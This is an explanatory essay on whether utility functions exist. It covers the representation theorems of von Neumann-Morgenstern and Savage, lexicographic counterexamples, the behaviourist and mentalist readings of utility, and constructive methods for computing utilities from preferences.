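# Do utility functions and rational agents exist? What the mathematics of decision theory proves

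## What it means to say that a utility function exists

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or should choose, when they cannot be sure what their actions will lead to. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers commonly describe a rational agent as one with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Such an agent takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. The mathematical support for this description comes mostly from the 1940s and 1950s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, proved that any sufficiently orderly set of preferences fits it. Scholars still dispute how much those proofs establish. A mathematician can prove that a function exists without being able to calculate any of its values or knowing whether anything in the agent's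 head or circuits corresponds to it.

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, once reduced the dispute to a dilemma. Their comments appeared under *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, which a user called multifoliaterose posted some time after January 2011. In the post's example, human extinction would cost 10²⁵ years of healthy life, and a billion-dollar project would cut the risk by one part in 100,000. The project would then save 10¹¹ healthy years per dollar on average, so it seems to beat every other charity even for someone who thinks the estimate is probably wrong. multifoliaterose distrusted this reasoning but could not say where it failed.

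Much of the discussion was about vocabulary. One participant complained that people kept describing their values with a utility function after admitting that the model was wrong for humans, and preferred the term "goal system", which has fewer technical connotations. Another who agreed added that proving something exists does not oblige anyone to use it. The reply was that either we use concepts that somebody has already proved to exist, or we may be speaking nonsense, depending on whether somebody later proves that our concepts make sense.

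The threat in that answer is fairly mild, because people did arithmetic meaningfully for thousands of years before Giuseppe Peano and others wrote down axioms for the whole numbers in the nineteenth century. A proof also does not guarantee that a concept will be used correctly, since a speaker can apply it to an agent that does not meet the proof's conditions. And "proved to exist" can refer to several quite different results, which are easier to tell apart once the terms are defined.

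### The basic terms

A preference relation records which options an agent ranks at least as high as which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* also starts with a relation between options, and at first leaves open what the relation describes about the agent.

Suppose Maria ranks a concert above a film, and a film above an evening at home. Any three descending numbers, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 5 and 0, make a utility function for that ranking. In decision theory, a lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maria can choose between the film and a coin toss that gives her either the concert, with utility 1, or the evening at home, with utility 0. The coin toss has expected utility 0.5, so she should take the film if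 its utility is 0.6 and the coin toss if the film's utility is 0.4. Her ranking of the three evenings fits both numbers, but her choices among lotteries show which is right. If she is indifferent between the film and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the concert and a 40 per cent chance of home, the film's utility is 0.6.

A representation theorem is a proof that a function of a certain form describes any preferences that obey certain axioms. In the version that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, as Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, states it, an agent's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that, for all lotteries *P* and *Q*,

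*P* ⪯ *Q* exactly when E_P(*u*) ≤ E_Q(*u*).

The left side means that the agent ranks *Q* at least as high as *P*, and the right side means that *Q* has at least as much expected utility as *P*.

Utility in this sense is neither happiness nor moral worth. Several people in the LessWrong thread confused it with utilitarianism, the moral theory on which everybody's welfare counts about equally, and others pointed out that a perfectly selfish agent can have a utility function too. Utility also need not be proportional to the amount of a good. One commenter described a person who values all healthy years equally but whose utility is the square root of the number saved. She prefers 100 years for certain (utility 10) to an even chance of 250 years or nothing (expected utility about 7.9), although the gamble saves 125 years on average. This is a real objection to the calculation in the original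 post, which multiplied probabilities by years as if years were utilities.

Maria chooses once, whereas most agents act, observe what happens and act again. For these agents, we evaluate a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every history of what the agent has done and observed. In the comments on another LessWrong post, *Against utility functions*, a critic objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem presupposes an agent who makes one plan at the beginning of time and sticks to it forever. A defender replied that planning as you go and choosing a complete policy at the start are mathematically equivalent. Game theorists use the same equivalence when they turn a game of many moves into a single choice of strategy. The defender granted that choosing a complete policy might take enormously more calculation, and it does. With two possible observations a day, a thirty-day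 policy has to cover more than a billion sequences of observations.

### A ranking that no utility function represents

An agent can have definite preferences and still have no utility function, because the options can't always be numbered in order of preference. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, points out that some finance textbooks get this wrong. Fama and Miller, for instance, claimed that two axioms were enough: completeness (of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitivity (an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C).

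The standard counterexample is a lexicographic preference, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. Each option is a pair of real numbers, the first measuring safety and the second comfort. The agent always chooses the safer option, however small the difference, and considers comfort only when two options are exactly equally safe. Her preferences are complete and transitive.

A short proof shows that she has no utility function. Dean gives it in the lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2*, and the answers to exercises in *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory* trace it to a footnote in a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. The proof starts by assuming that she does have a utility function *u*.

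1. For every level of safety *a*, she prefers (*a*, 2) to (*a*, 1), so *u*(*a*, 2) is greater than *u*(*a*, 1). The two values mark out an interval on the number line, and every real number *a* has an interval of its own.
2. If *b* is greater than *a*, she prefers (*b*, 1) to (*a*, 2). The interval for *b* therefore begins above the point where the interval for *a* ends, and no two intervals overlap.
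3. Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. Pick one from each. Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of *a* get different fractions.
4. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But the fractions can all go into one numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers cannot. So there is no such *u*.

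The counterexample depends on the number of options, not on any confusion in the agent. Dean also proves that a utility function always exists when the options fit into a numbered list. To construct one, we can go down the list and give each new option a number that puts it in the right place among those already on the scale. This is always possible because there is another number between any two numbers. The same dictionary ranking, restricted to pairs of fractions, therefore has a utility function. A digital computer can store descriptions of only a listable collection of options, so the counterexample applies to the idealised agents, common in economics, whose options form a continuum.

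For a continuum of options, a utility function exists if the ranking meets one further condition, that a strict preference always survives sufficiently small changes to the two options. Dean's notes include a proof. The dictionary ranking fails this condition because (1, 2) is better than (1, 1), but the slightest increase in the safety of the worse pair reverses the order. Varma points out that a ranking of the points on a single line can also lack a utility function. One example ranks numbers by their distance from zero and breaks ties in favour of the positive number. The earlier proof applies to this ranking, with −*a* and *a* in place of the two pairs.

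### Six claims in one phrase

Someone who announces that a utility function or a rational agent "exists" may be making any of the following claims.

1. The definition is consistent. This is a low bar. To show that the usual axioms of rational preference do not contradict one another, it is enough to produce one agent that obeys them all, and an agent who is indifferent between everything will do.

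2. A function exists by a classical proof. Classical logic contains the law of the excluded middle, the rule that every statement is true or its negation is, and with its help one can prove that a thing exists while having no idea which thing it is. Take √2 raised to the power √2. If the result is rational, then an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 once more; the answer is 2, and the same conclusion follows. Such a pair of numbers exists either way, and the argument leaves it open which pair it is.

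3. The function is unique up to a stated change of scale. With sure outcomes only, any numbers in the right order will serve. Preferences among lotteries narrow the choice to a single function, except that one may multiply it by a positive number or add a constant, a freedom that *zero utils why utility wants to be additive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also notes. So if a person assigns 4 to cheesecake and 2 to paperclips (an example from the LessWrong thread), it does not follow that she wants cheesecake twice as much. Add 10 to both numbers and they describe the same choices.

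4. Somebody can construct or compute it. Lopez-Wild's rough test is whether an algorithm exists that takes a coded description of an outcome or a gamble and returns a code for its utility. Where there are finitely many outcomes and lotteries, one can write out a suitable function explicitly. Dean's procedure for a numbered list is also a method of construction, provided that somebody can answer each question about which of two options the agent prefers.

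5. Somebody can compute it in reasonable time. Computability theory, as Lopez-Wild explains, allows a machine any finite amount of time and memory, and a problem that is solvable on those terms may still be hopeless in practice. Complexity theory is the study of what a machine can do within limits.

6. A real system contains it. A programmer can write a utility function into a program, and then no theorem is necessary to show that it is there. For a human being or an animal the question is much harder. A function that fits the behaviour is not enough, since one can always give the value 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, a trick over which the LessWrong thread also quarrelled.

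Many disagreements about utility functions come from answering one of these claims with evidence for another. *Against utility functions* lists further conditions that people constantly violate: the agent must know probabilities and utilities to arbitrary precision and must compute the utilities in time to act. A commenter replied that neither the theorem nor the concept includes these conditions, which apply to an agent built to evaluate each possible action against an explicit representation of its utility function. The commenter is right about the theorem. But *Against utility functions* is about ethics and seeks a theory that people could use to decide what to do, which would require someone to calculate the utilities.

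### A summary of choices, or a cause of them

Whether a real system contains a utility function depends on what would count as containing one, and here decision theorists divide. On the behaviourist reading a utility function only summarises an agent's choices. Maria's 0.6 for the film is shorthand for the fact that she would swap it for a 60 per cent chance of the concert. On the mentalist reading the number describes something real inside her, a strength of desire, which helps to cause the swap. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare the mentalist's utilities with electrons: nobody observes them directly, and they are real all the same. (The behaviourist of decision theory need not belong to the school of psychology with that name. Lopez-Wild uses the word simply for someone who denies that the derived functions are real.)

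The classic behaviourist statement, quoted by Lopez-Wild, is Milton Friedman and Savage's claim that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utility". On this view, the hypothesis should be judged by its predictions, whether or not anyone calculates anything. The philosopher James Joyce has a similar view of rational choice. He requires only that a third party who knows a person's preferences could represent them by expected utility, even if the person lacks the concept. David Lewis, by contrast, wrote of probability and utility functions as guiding a person's conduct, though he thought it most unlikely that a real person could store so much information. Mentalists also disagree about whether people can find their utilities by introspection or have to infer them from something else, such as their own choices.

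Economists have been the most stubborn defenders of the behaviourist reading. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued for "mindless economics", which holds that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, that two theories implying the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should ideally represent people as maximising something. Dietrich and List reply that the evidence open to a science grows as its instruments improve, so economists have no principled reason to exclude what people say or what happens in their bodies. They add that a theory is usually about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived. I think the reply does no more than remove a bad argument against mentalism.

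It does not show that utilities are among the hidden things that exist. Showing that would require evidence that choices alone do not supply.

*Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the descriptive aim of characterising and explaining the choices people are disposed to make from the normative aim of giving an account of the choices they ought to be disposed to make. Lopez-Wild points out that either aim can go with either reading of utility. An economist with a descriptive aim can use the axioms of a representation theorem as a test. If people's preferences break one of them, people do not behave as if they maximised expected utility. A philosopher with a normative aim can argue that the axioms are plainly reasonable, and that maximising expected utility is therefore reasonable too. Not everyone accepts this conclusion. Lara Buchak,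 for example, has developed an alternative in which an agent may give extra weight to unlikely disasters.

Philosophers disagree about which reading suits which aim. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading for descriptive work but considers the behaviourist one indispensable for normative work. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, is closer to the economists' behaviourism. Most philosophers in the field want decision theory to explain choices by beliefs and desires, as everyday explanations do, and think this requires mentalism. Thoma argues that even they should read preferences behaviourally.

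Suppose that the person with the square-root utility function desires healthy years in proportion to their number and is simply cautious with gambles. Her preferences can still obey every axiom, and the theorem then yields the square root as the function whose expectation she maximises. For a behaviourist, that function is her utility. A mentalist who identifies utility with strength of desire has to say that she does not maximise expected utility, and the axioms give her no reason to start. An argument from the axioms alone can therefore support maximising expected utility in the behaviourist's sense, but not in the mentalist's.

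A review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a problem for behaviourism. If preferences are just choices, decision theory can require an agent to be consistent, but it cannot restrict her choices in new situations or explain what causes them. Suppose Maria is offered a ticket to the opera, which she has never had the chance to choose before. Her past choices among concerts, films and evenings at home do not determine a utility for it. Whether she accepts or refuses, the behaviourist can assign a utility afterwards that fits, as long as the choice is consistent with her others.

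## The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern

If Maria's preferences are orderly enough, her past choices can determine how she ranks any number of new combinations of things she has already compared, though they can't determine the utility of an opera that nobody has ever offered her. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out how orderly her preferences must be.

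### The four axioms

The agent ranks lotteries. As before, *P* ⪯ *Q* means she ranks *Q* at least as high as *P*. We write *P* ≺ *Q* if she strictly prefers *Q*, and *P* ∼ *Q* if she is indifferent. For any probability α, the mixture α*P* + (1 − α)*R* gives her *P* with probability α and *R* otherwise.

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, *P* ⪯ *Q* or *Q* ⪯ *P*.
2. Transitivity: if *P* ⪯ *Q* and *Q* ⪯ *R*, then *P* ⪯ *R*.
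3. Continuity: if *P* ≺ *Q* ≺ *R*, then there are probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that α*P* + (1 − α)*R* ≺ *Q* ≺ β*P* + (1 − β)*R*.
4. Independence: for any lottery *R* and any α above 0 and up to 1, *P* ⪯ *Q* exactly when α*P* + (1 − α)*R* ⪯ α*Q* + (1 − α)*R*.

Continuity means that a mixture of the best and worst options is worse than the middle option if the chance of the worst is large enough, and better if it is small enough. Let *P* be death, *Q* one pound and *R* two pounds. The axiom then requires the agent to accept some tiny risk of death for the extra pound. Anyone who crosses a busy road to buy cheaper milk has accepted a trade of that kind, though the requirement sounds outrageous. The idea behind independence is that if a biased coin gives the agent *R* on tails whatever she chooses, only the difference between *P* and *Q* on heads should matter to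 her choice.

The definition of a mixture also assumes that a coin toss for a raffle ticket is the same lottery as a single draw with the same final chances. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preferences and Utility*, makes this a separate axiom, nicknamed "no fun in gambling". If an agent enjoys the suspense of a second draw, the description of the outcomes has to include her enjoyment.

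It is easy to misstate the continuity axiom by writing weak preferences in place of strict ones. The preprint by Lopez-Wild prints the axiom with ⪯ throughout, and an ordinary maximiser of expected utility violates this version. Suppose Maria likes the film exactly as much as the concert, and both more than an evening at home. The weak version requires some lottery between home and the concert, with a nonzero chance of home, that is at least as good as the film. No such lottery exists, because any chance of home makes it worse than the film.

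*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a version of the theorem for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The continuity axiom in this version has a similar fault. When the best two options tie, it requires some mixture of the best and the worst to be strictly better than the best, which the independence axiom forbids. Only an agent who is indifferent between everything can satisfy all of Li's axioms. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises, but a person has to check that the premises describe the intended agents.

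### From a ranking to a scale

If the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, we can assign 0 to every lottery. Otherwise, we choose two options *A* and *C* with *A* ≺ *C*, and assign 0 to *A* and 1 to *C*. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can take *A* to be the worst and *C* the best, so that every lottery lies between them. Let *L*(*p*) be the lottery that gives *C* with probability *p* and *A* otherwise.

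1. A higher chance of *C* is always better. First mix both *A* and *C* with *A*. The first mixture is still *A* and the second is *L*(*p*), so by independence *A* ≺ *L*(*p*) for every *p* above 0. Now let *q* be smaller than *p*. We can obtain *L*(*q*) from *L*(*p*) by replacing part of it with *A*, which is worse, so by independence *L*(*q*) ≺ *L*(*p*).

2. Any option *B* strictly between *A* and *C* balances exactly one mixture. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, *L*(*p*) starts out worse than *B* and ends up better, and by step 1 it never falls back. Let *p*\* be the point at which the worse mixtures end. Suppose that *L*(*p*\*) were itself worse than *B*. By continuity, we could then add a small chance of *C* and still have a mixture worse than *B*, beyond the point where such mixtures end. A matching argument, with a small chance of *A*, shows that *L*(*p*\*) cannot be better than *B* either.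 By completeness, the agent must be indifferent. By step 1, no other mixture balances *B*.

3. Call that probability the utility of *B*, so that *u*(*B*) = *p*\*. If two options balance different mixtures, the agent prefers the one that balances the higher chance of *C*, by transitivity and step 1. Higher numbers therefore go with preferred options.

4. Utilities behave as averages. Suppose *B* ∼ *L*(*p*) and *D* ∼ *L*(*q*), and consider α*B* + (1 − α)*D*. By independence, we can replace *B* with *L*(*p*) and *D* with *L*(*q*), and the agent will be indifferent to the exchange. What remains is a lottery over *A* and *C* alone, in which *C* has probability α*p* + (1 − α)*q*. So *u*(α*B* + (1 − α)*D*) = α*u*(*B*) + (1 − α)*u*(*D*). By repeating this for each outcome of a longer lottery, we get its expected utility.

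5. The scale extends beyond *A* and *C*. If *D* is better than *C*, then *C* lies between *A* and *D*, and by step 2 it balances some probability *r* of *D* with *A* otherwise. The averaging rule requires *r* × *u*(*D*) = 1, so *u*(*D*) = 1/*r*. If *E* is worse than *A*, then *A* balances a probability *s* of *C* with *E* otherwise, and *u*(*E*) = −*s*/(1 − *s*).

If the concert is as good to Maria as an 80 per cent chance of a weekend in Paris and a 20 per cent chance of an evening at home, Paris has utility 1/0.8, or 1.25. If an evening at home is as good to her as an 80 per cent chance of the concert and a 20 per cent chance of a night in hospital, the hospital has utility −4.

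The theorem also holds in the other direction. Numbers are always comparable and their order is transitive. When two lotteries share a component, it adds the same amount to both averages. Anyone who maximises expected utility therefore obeys the axioms. (This proof covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, and lotteries with infinitely many need a further condition.)

*Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a shorter derivation from six axioms. It assumes outright that a higher chance of the better outcome is better and that a balancing probability exists. Its example of an investor shows how one might approach the balancing point by trial. She prefers $300,000 to an even chance of a million dollars or nothing, but prefers the gamble to $275,000. If nothing has utility 0 and a million dollars has utility 1, the sum with utility 0.5 therefore lies between $275,000 and $300,000.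 The example does not settle whether such trials amount to a method of computing utilities.

### A scale for three evenings

Let *A* be Maria's evening at home, *B* the film and *C* the concert. She is indifferent between the film and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the concert and a 40 per cent chance of staying home. We can use this one fact to work out how she would choose between options she may never have considered.

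She finds the film exactly as good as a lottery that gives her the concert with probability 0.6 and home otherwise. By step 1, she therefore prefers the film to an even lottery over home and the concert, which gives her the concert with probability only 0.5. She also prefers an even lottery over the film and the concert to one that gives her the concert with probability 0.75 and home otherwise, because replacing the film with its equivalent lottery raises the probability of the concert to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8.

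Every other lottery over the three evenings has a place on the same scale. If there are ten outcomes and we know the best and the worst, eight such answers determine how the agent ranks the infinitely many lotteries over them.

The table gives the results on the original scale and on two others, which describe the same preferences.

| Option | *u* | 10*u* + 20 | *u* − 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 20 | −0.2 |
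| Even lottery over home and concert | 0.5 | 25 | 0.3 |
| Film | 0.6 | 26 | 0.4 |
| 75% chance of concert, otherwise home | 0.75 | 27.5 | 0.55 |
| Even lottery over film and concert | 0.8 | 28 | 0.6 |
| Concert | 1 | 30 | 0.8 |

The order of the options is the same in each column, and so are the ratios of differences in utility. The difference between home and the film is always one and a half times the difference between the film and the concert. But the concert has about 1.67 times the utility of the film on the first scale, 1.15 times on the second, and exactly twice on the third. Whether the concert is "twice as good" as the film therefore depends on the scale, as it did for the cheesecake and the paperclips. Since we could also multiply all of Maria's utilities by a thousand, the theorem gives no basis for adding her utilities to anyone else's.

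No other kind of change is possible. Let *v* be any second function whose expected values rank the lotteries correctly. Since *B* is exactly as good as a lottery that gives *C* with probability *u*(*B*) and *A* otherwise, *v*(*B*) = *v*(*A*) + [*v*(*C*) − *v*(*A*)] × *u*(*B*). So *v* is *u* multiplied by the positive number *v*(*C*) − *v*(*A*) and shifted by the constant *v*(*A*). If we square Maria's utilities instead, the sure evenings stay in order, but the film falls to 0.36, below the coin toss at 0.5, even though she prefers the film.

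### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms restrict the pattern of preferences but not their content. *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes Chris, who badly wants a $30 toy, would also like a $20 one, and has little other use for money. With $29, Chris would gladly bet $9 to win $1 on a coin toss. The bet loses $4 on average, but it is sensible for Chris because winning makes the $30 toy affordable and losing still leaves enough for the $20 one.

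Applying the theorem also requires deciding what counts as an outcome. Maurice Allais devised two choices in 1953 that show why this matters. The first is between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of a million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of a million and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Many people choose the certain million in the first case and the 10 per cent chance in the second. In each case, both options share an 89 per cent chance of the same result (a million in the first, nothing in the second), and the options for the remaining 11 per cent are identical in the two cases. This pair of answers therefore violates the independence axiom, and no utility function over sums of money fits it.

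One can defend the answers by saying that getting nothing after refusing a certain million is worse than getting nothing after a long shot. If these are two different outcomes, the answers do not violate independence. The theorem is compatible with either description. But if every choice were treated as having its own distinct outcomes, the axioms would exclude no pattern of choices.

Some distinctions are also hard to defend. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the options were to save 200 for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When that option was worded as 400 people dying, 22 per cent chose it. To reconcile these choices with expected utility by redescribing the outcomes, we would have to treat 200 survivors and 400 deaths among the same 600 people as different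 outcomes.

The theorem proves that a utility function exists if an agent's preferences obey the axioms. It doesn't give anyone a reason to obey them. *Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a rational agent as one who satisfies its six axioms, and leaves readers to judge whether that is what they mean by rationality. Li describes independence as often the most controversial axiom, and gives the Allais choices as the best-known challenge to it. Completeness is also an idealisation, since people sometimes find options difficult to compare.

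Finally, the agent need not calculate anything. The proof derives the numbers from the preferences, so it doesn't support the idea that Maria prefers the film *because* its utility is 0.6. Lopez-Wild quotes Joyce on this point: "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure."

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the probabilities, as a roulette player does. In most decisions, people don't know the probabilities and may disagree about them, as they might about the chance of rain on Saturday. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, an idea Frank Ramsey had developed in the 1920s.

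Savage's agent ranks acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, Maria may choose between receiving £10 if it rains on Saturday and receiving £10 if her team wins. If she prefers the bet on rain, we can conclude that she thinks rain is more probable, since the bets are otherwise alike. Savage's axioms ensure that she would make the same choice for any other prize worth having.

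To turn this order into numbers, we can compare rain with coin tosses. Suppose she is equally willing to bet on any of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain, her probability for rain is about 0.30. More tosses give a more precise figure. Once every event has a probability, every act is in effect a lottery, and the utilities follow much as before. Savage proved that exactly one probability function, with one utility function up to scale, represents the agent as maximising expected utility.

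The theorem needs more than preferences. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, points out that someone must first decide what the agent regards as a state and what as an outcome. The states must also be independent of what she does. And she must rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including strange acts such as one that gives her a dry walk home in a downpour.

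Savage also assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose Maria values everything twice as much on a wet day and gives rain a probability of one third. A £10 bet on rain is worth ⅓ × 2 to her, and a £10 bet on dry weather is worth ⅔ × 1. She is indifferent between the bets, so Savage's method assigns rain a probability of one half instead of one third, even though her preferences can satisfy all of his axioms.

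### Whether the representation describes a mind

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, mention this problem, but their main objection is the more general one that being able to represent something in a certain way does not show that it is that way. For example, we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it does not follow that there is a teller inside.

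Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's method still yields the old Holmes's probabilities and utilities. A critic may reply that no mind could work like this. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection adds a claim about psychology that does not follow from the theorem.

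In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued that the same preferences have a rival representation. A simple version replaces each probability *p* with a degree of belief *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. These numbers are not probabilities, because heads and tails on a fair coin get 5.5 each but "heads or tails" gets 10 instead of 11. If the agent weights utilities by (*b* − 1)/9, she makes the same choices as before. Savage's uniqueness result does not exclude this representation, because it establishes only that no second *probability* function would make her a maximiser of *expected utility*.

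Meacham and Weisberg give an example that is harder than *b* to dismiss as *p* in other units. They replace *p* with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, which turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 into 0, 8 and 98. This preserves the order of the beliefs but not the relative distances between them. Zynda accepted the consequence that only the order is real. On this view, an agent can think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about whether she thinks it *much* more likely.

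Meacham and Weisberg object to this because the distances help to explain what people do. People decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they take a little longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The argument is persuasive, but it relies on evidence such as hesitation, which is not part of a preference ranking. It therefore supports realism about degrees of belief, but not the claim that the theorem reveals them.

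Identifying the derived functions with real beliefs and desires requires a further premise, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that no version of it works. As an empirical claim, it conflicts with the psychological evidence. People make the Allais choices, and in experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic they reversed their preferences in ways that break transitivity. Many will cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. A weaker version is that people approximately maximise expected utility, but rival theories such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predict their choices better, though some economists dispute this. Alternatively, one can define "belief" and "utility" as whatever the theorem yields. Then anyone who breaks the axioms has no utilities, and everyone else maximises expected utility by definition, which makes the advice to do so empty.

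The argument that people *ought* to maximise expected utility has the same gap. Jones has a glass of whisky, and drinking it would maximise his expected utility given his desires, but he pours it down the sink. If his behaviour matches that of an expected-utility maximiser with puritanical desires, he obeys the axioms even though he has acted against his own desires.

A defender can make the weaker claim that people should act *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this only means people should obey the axioms, which was the starting assumption. The two claims are logically equivalent, but the objection understates what the theorem shows. It is not obvious from the four axioms that a single answer about the film determines Maria's preferences among all lotteries over her three evenings.

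The philosopher David Christensen proposed replacing the claim about psychology with a norm that if you are more confident of one event than of another, you ought to prefer a bet on the first to a bet on the second for the same prize. He hoped to derive from this that degrees of belief ought to be probabilities. But the distorted numbers 0, 8 and 98 satisfy the norm as well as 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 do, because the norm concerns only the order of the numbers. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees with Meacham and Weisberg about the gap. He instead starts with probabilities and utilities and justifies the rule for combining them from dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some.

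Elliott's reply is to look for a better theorem. He grants that the existing ones suit only "hyperrational angels", but sees no argument that a theorem for ordinary people is impossible. His own applies to a limited class of two-outcome gambles and leaves the rest of a person's preferences alone. The construction starts, as Ramsey's did, by finding a proposition to which she gives a probability of one half. She prefers one prize to another, but does not mind which of them she gets if the proposition is true and which if it is false. Gambles on such a proposition then reveal the differences in utility between prizes. If she prefers an even chance of *w* or *z* to an even chance of *x* or *y*, then *u*(*w*) − *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*). With the utilities in place, her degree of belief in any other proposition is

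(utility of the gamble − utility of the worse prize) / (utility of the better prize − utility of the worse prize).

These beliefs need not be coherent. In Elliott's example, the prizes have utilities 1 and 0, a gamble on *P* is worth 0.75, and a gamble on "*P* or *Q*" is worth 0.25. The person is therefore less confident of "*P* or *Q*" than of *P*, although *P* implies "*P* or *Q*". No probability function allows this, but people who fail to notice an implication may well have such beliefs. Degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation must still add up to 1, and propositions that the person regards as equivalent must get the same degree of belief. The degrees of belief are unique, and the utilities are unique up to scale.

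This theorem answers much of the complaint that such theorems apply only to perfect reasoners, but it has drawbacks. The basic version requires a complete ranking of the gambles and precise utilities for them, and the degree of belief one derives must not depend on the size of the prizes. One also has to know in advance which propositions the person has any opinion about. The theorem does not rule out Zynda's rival agent either. One of Elliott's empirical premises is that people actually evaluate this limited class of gambles by expected utility. He also doubts that preferences could ever settle everything about a person's beliefs, because people form beliefs through perception and reasoning, and a ranking of gambles shows only how those beliefs affect choice.

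## Computing a utility function from preferences

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, the film has utility 0.6 because Maria would swap it for a 60 per cent chance of the concert and a 40 per cent chance of an evening at home. The proof shows that a balancing probability must exist, because the real numbers have no gaps. It does not include a search for that probability, such as offering Maria different mixtures of the concert and the evening at home until one balances the film. Lopez-Wild finds the same omission in Peter Fishburn's textbook version, which proves that there is exactly one balancing probability but does not construct it.

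An economist who wants to predict choices by calculating expected utilities needs the utility function itself, not just a proof that one exists. Li used Lean to verify that a utility function exists and is unique up to scale. This check does not supply the function, because Lean accepts classical as well as constructive proofs, and a classical proof can show that a function exists without giving a way to compute it.

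### Searching for the balancing probability

Suppose first that Maria answers every question immediately and correctly, including when she is indifferent. We ask whether she prefers the film to an even lottery over the concert and home. She does, so the film's utility is between 1/2 and 1. She prefers a 3/4 chance of the concert to the film, which narrows the interval to between 1/2 and 3/4. She also prefers a 5/8 chance to the film, but she prefers the film to a 9/16 chance, so its utility is between 9/16 and 5/8. Each question halves the interval, so ten questions make it narrower than a thousandth.

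The search can fail if she has to work out her answers. Suppose she estimates the value of some option *B* by a long calculation. After an hour she knows that *B* is worth between a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of the concert, after two hours between 0.49 and 0.51, and so on. She can say that *B* is better than the even lottery once the whole range lies above 1/2, and worse once it lies below. If *B* is worth exactly 1/2, neither ever happens. She also can't conclude after a long wait that the two are equal, since another hour of calculation might reveal a difference, so the search never gets past its first question.

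We can repair it by running two programs at once. One checks whether *B* is worth more than 1/3, and the other checks whether *B* is worth less than 2/3. At least one of these is true, and a true one can be confirmed in finite time. We keep the interval from 1/3 to 1 if the first program finishes, or the interval from 0 to 2/3 if the second does. When *B* is worth exactly 1/2, both programs eventually finish, and we can use whichever is faster. We then divide the remaining interval into thirds and repeat.

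Each round now removes only a third of the interval, so shrinking it below a thousandth takes 18 rounds instead of ten. But the search never stalls, so it can find the utility of *B* to any precision, even if nobody ever finds out whether Maria prefers *B* to the even lottery.

### Preferences that depend on what the agent knows

*Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) develops a version of the theorem for agents who are still finding things out. It uses constructive mathematics, which accepts a proof that something exists only if the proof gives a method for producing it, and which does not assume the law of the excluded middle.

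In this theory, lotteries and preferences can vary with the agent's stage of knowledge. A statement holds at a stage if the agent can confirm it there, and it then holds at every later stage. Suppose Maria prefers a picnic to a museum whenever the temperature is above 20 degrees, and the museum whenever it is below. Her thermometer has a margin of error, which she can make as small as she likes but never eliminate. If it is 22 degrees, she can confirm with a precise enough reading that she prefers the picnic. If it is exactly 20 degrees, every reading is consistent with temperatures both above and below 20, so she can't confirm either preference.

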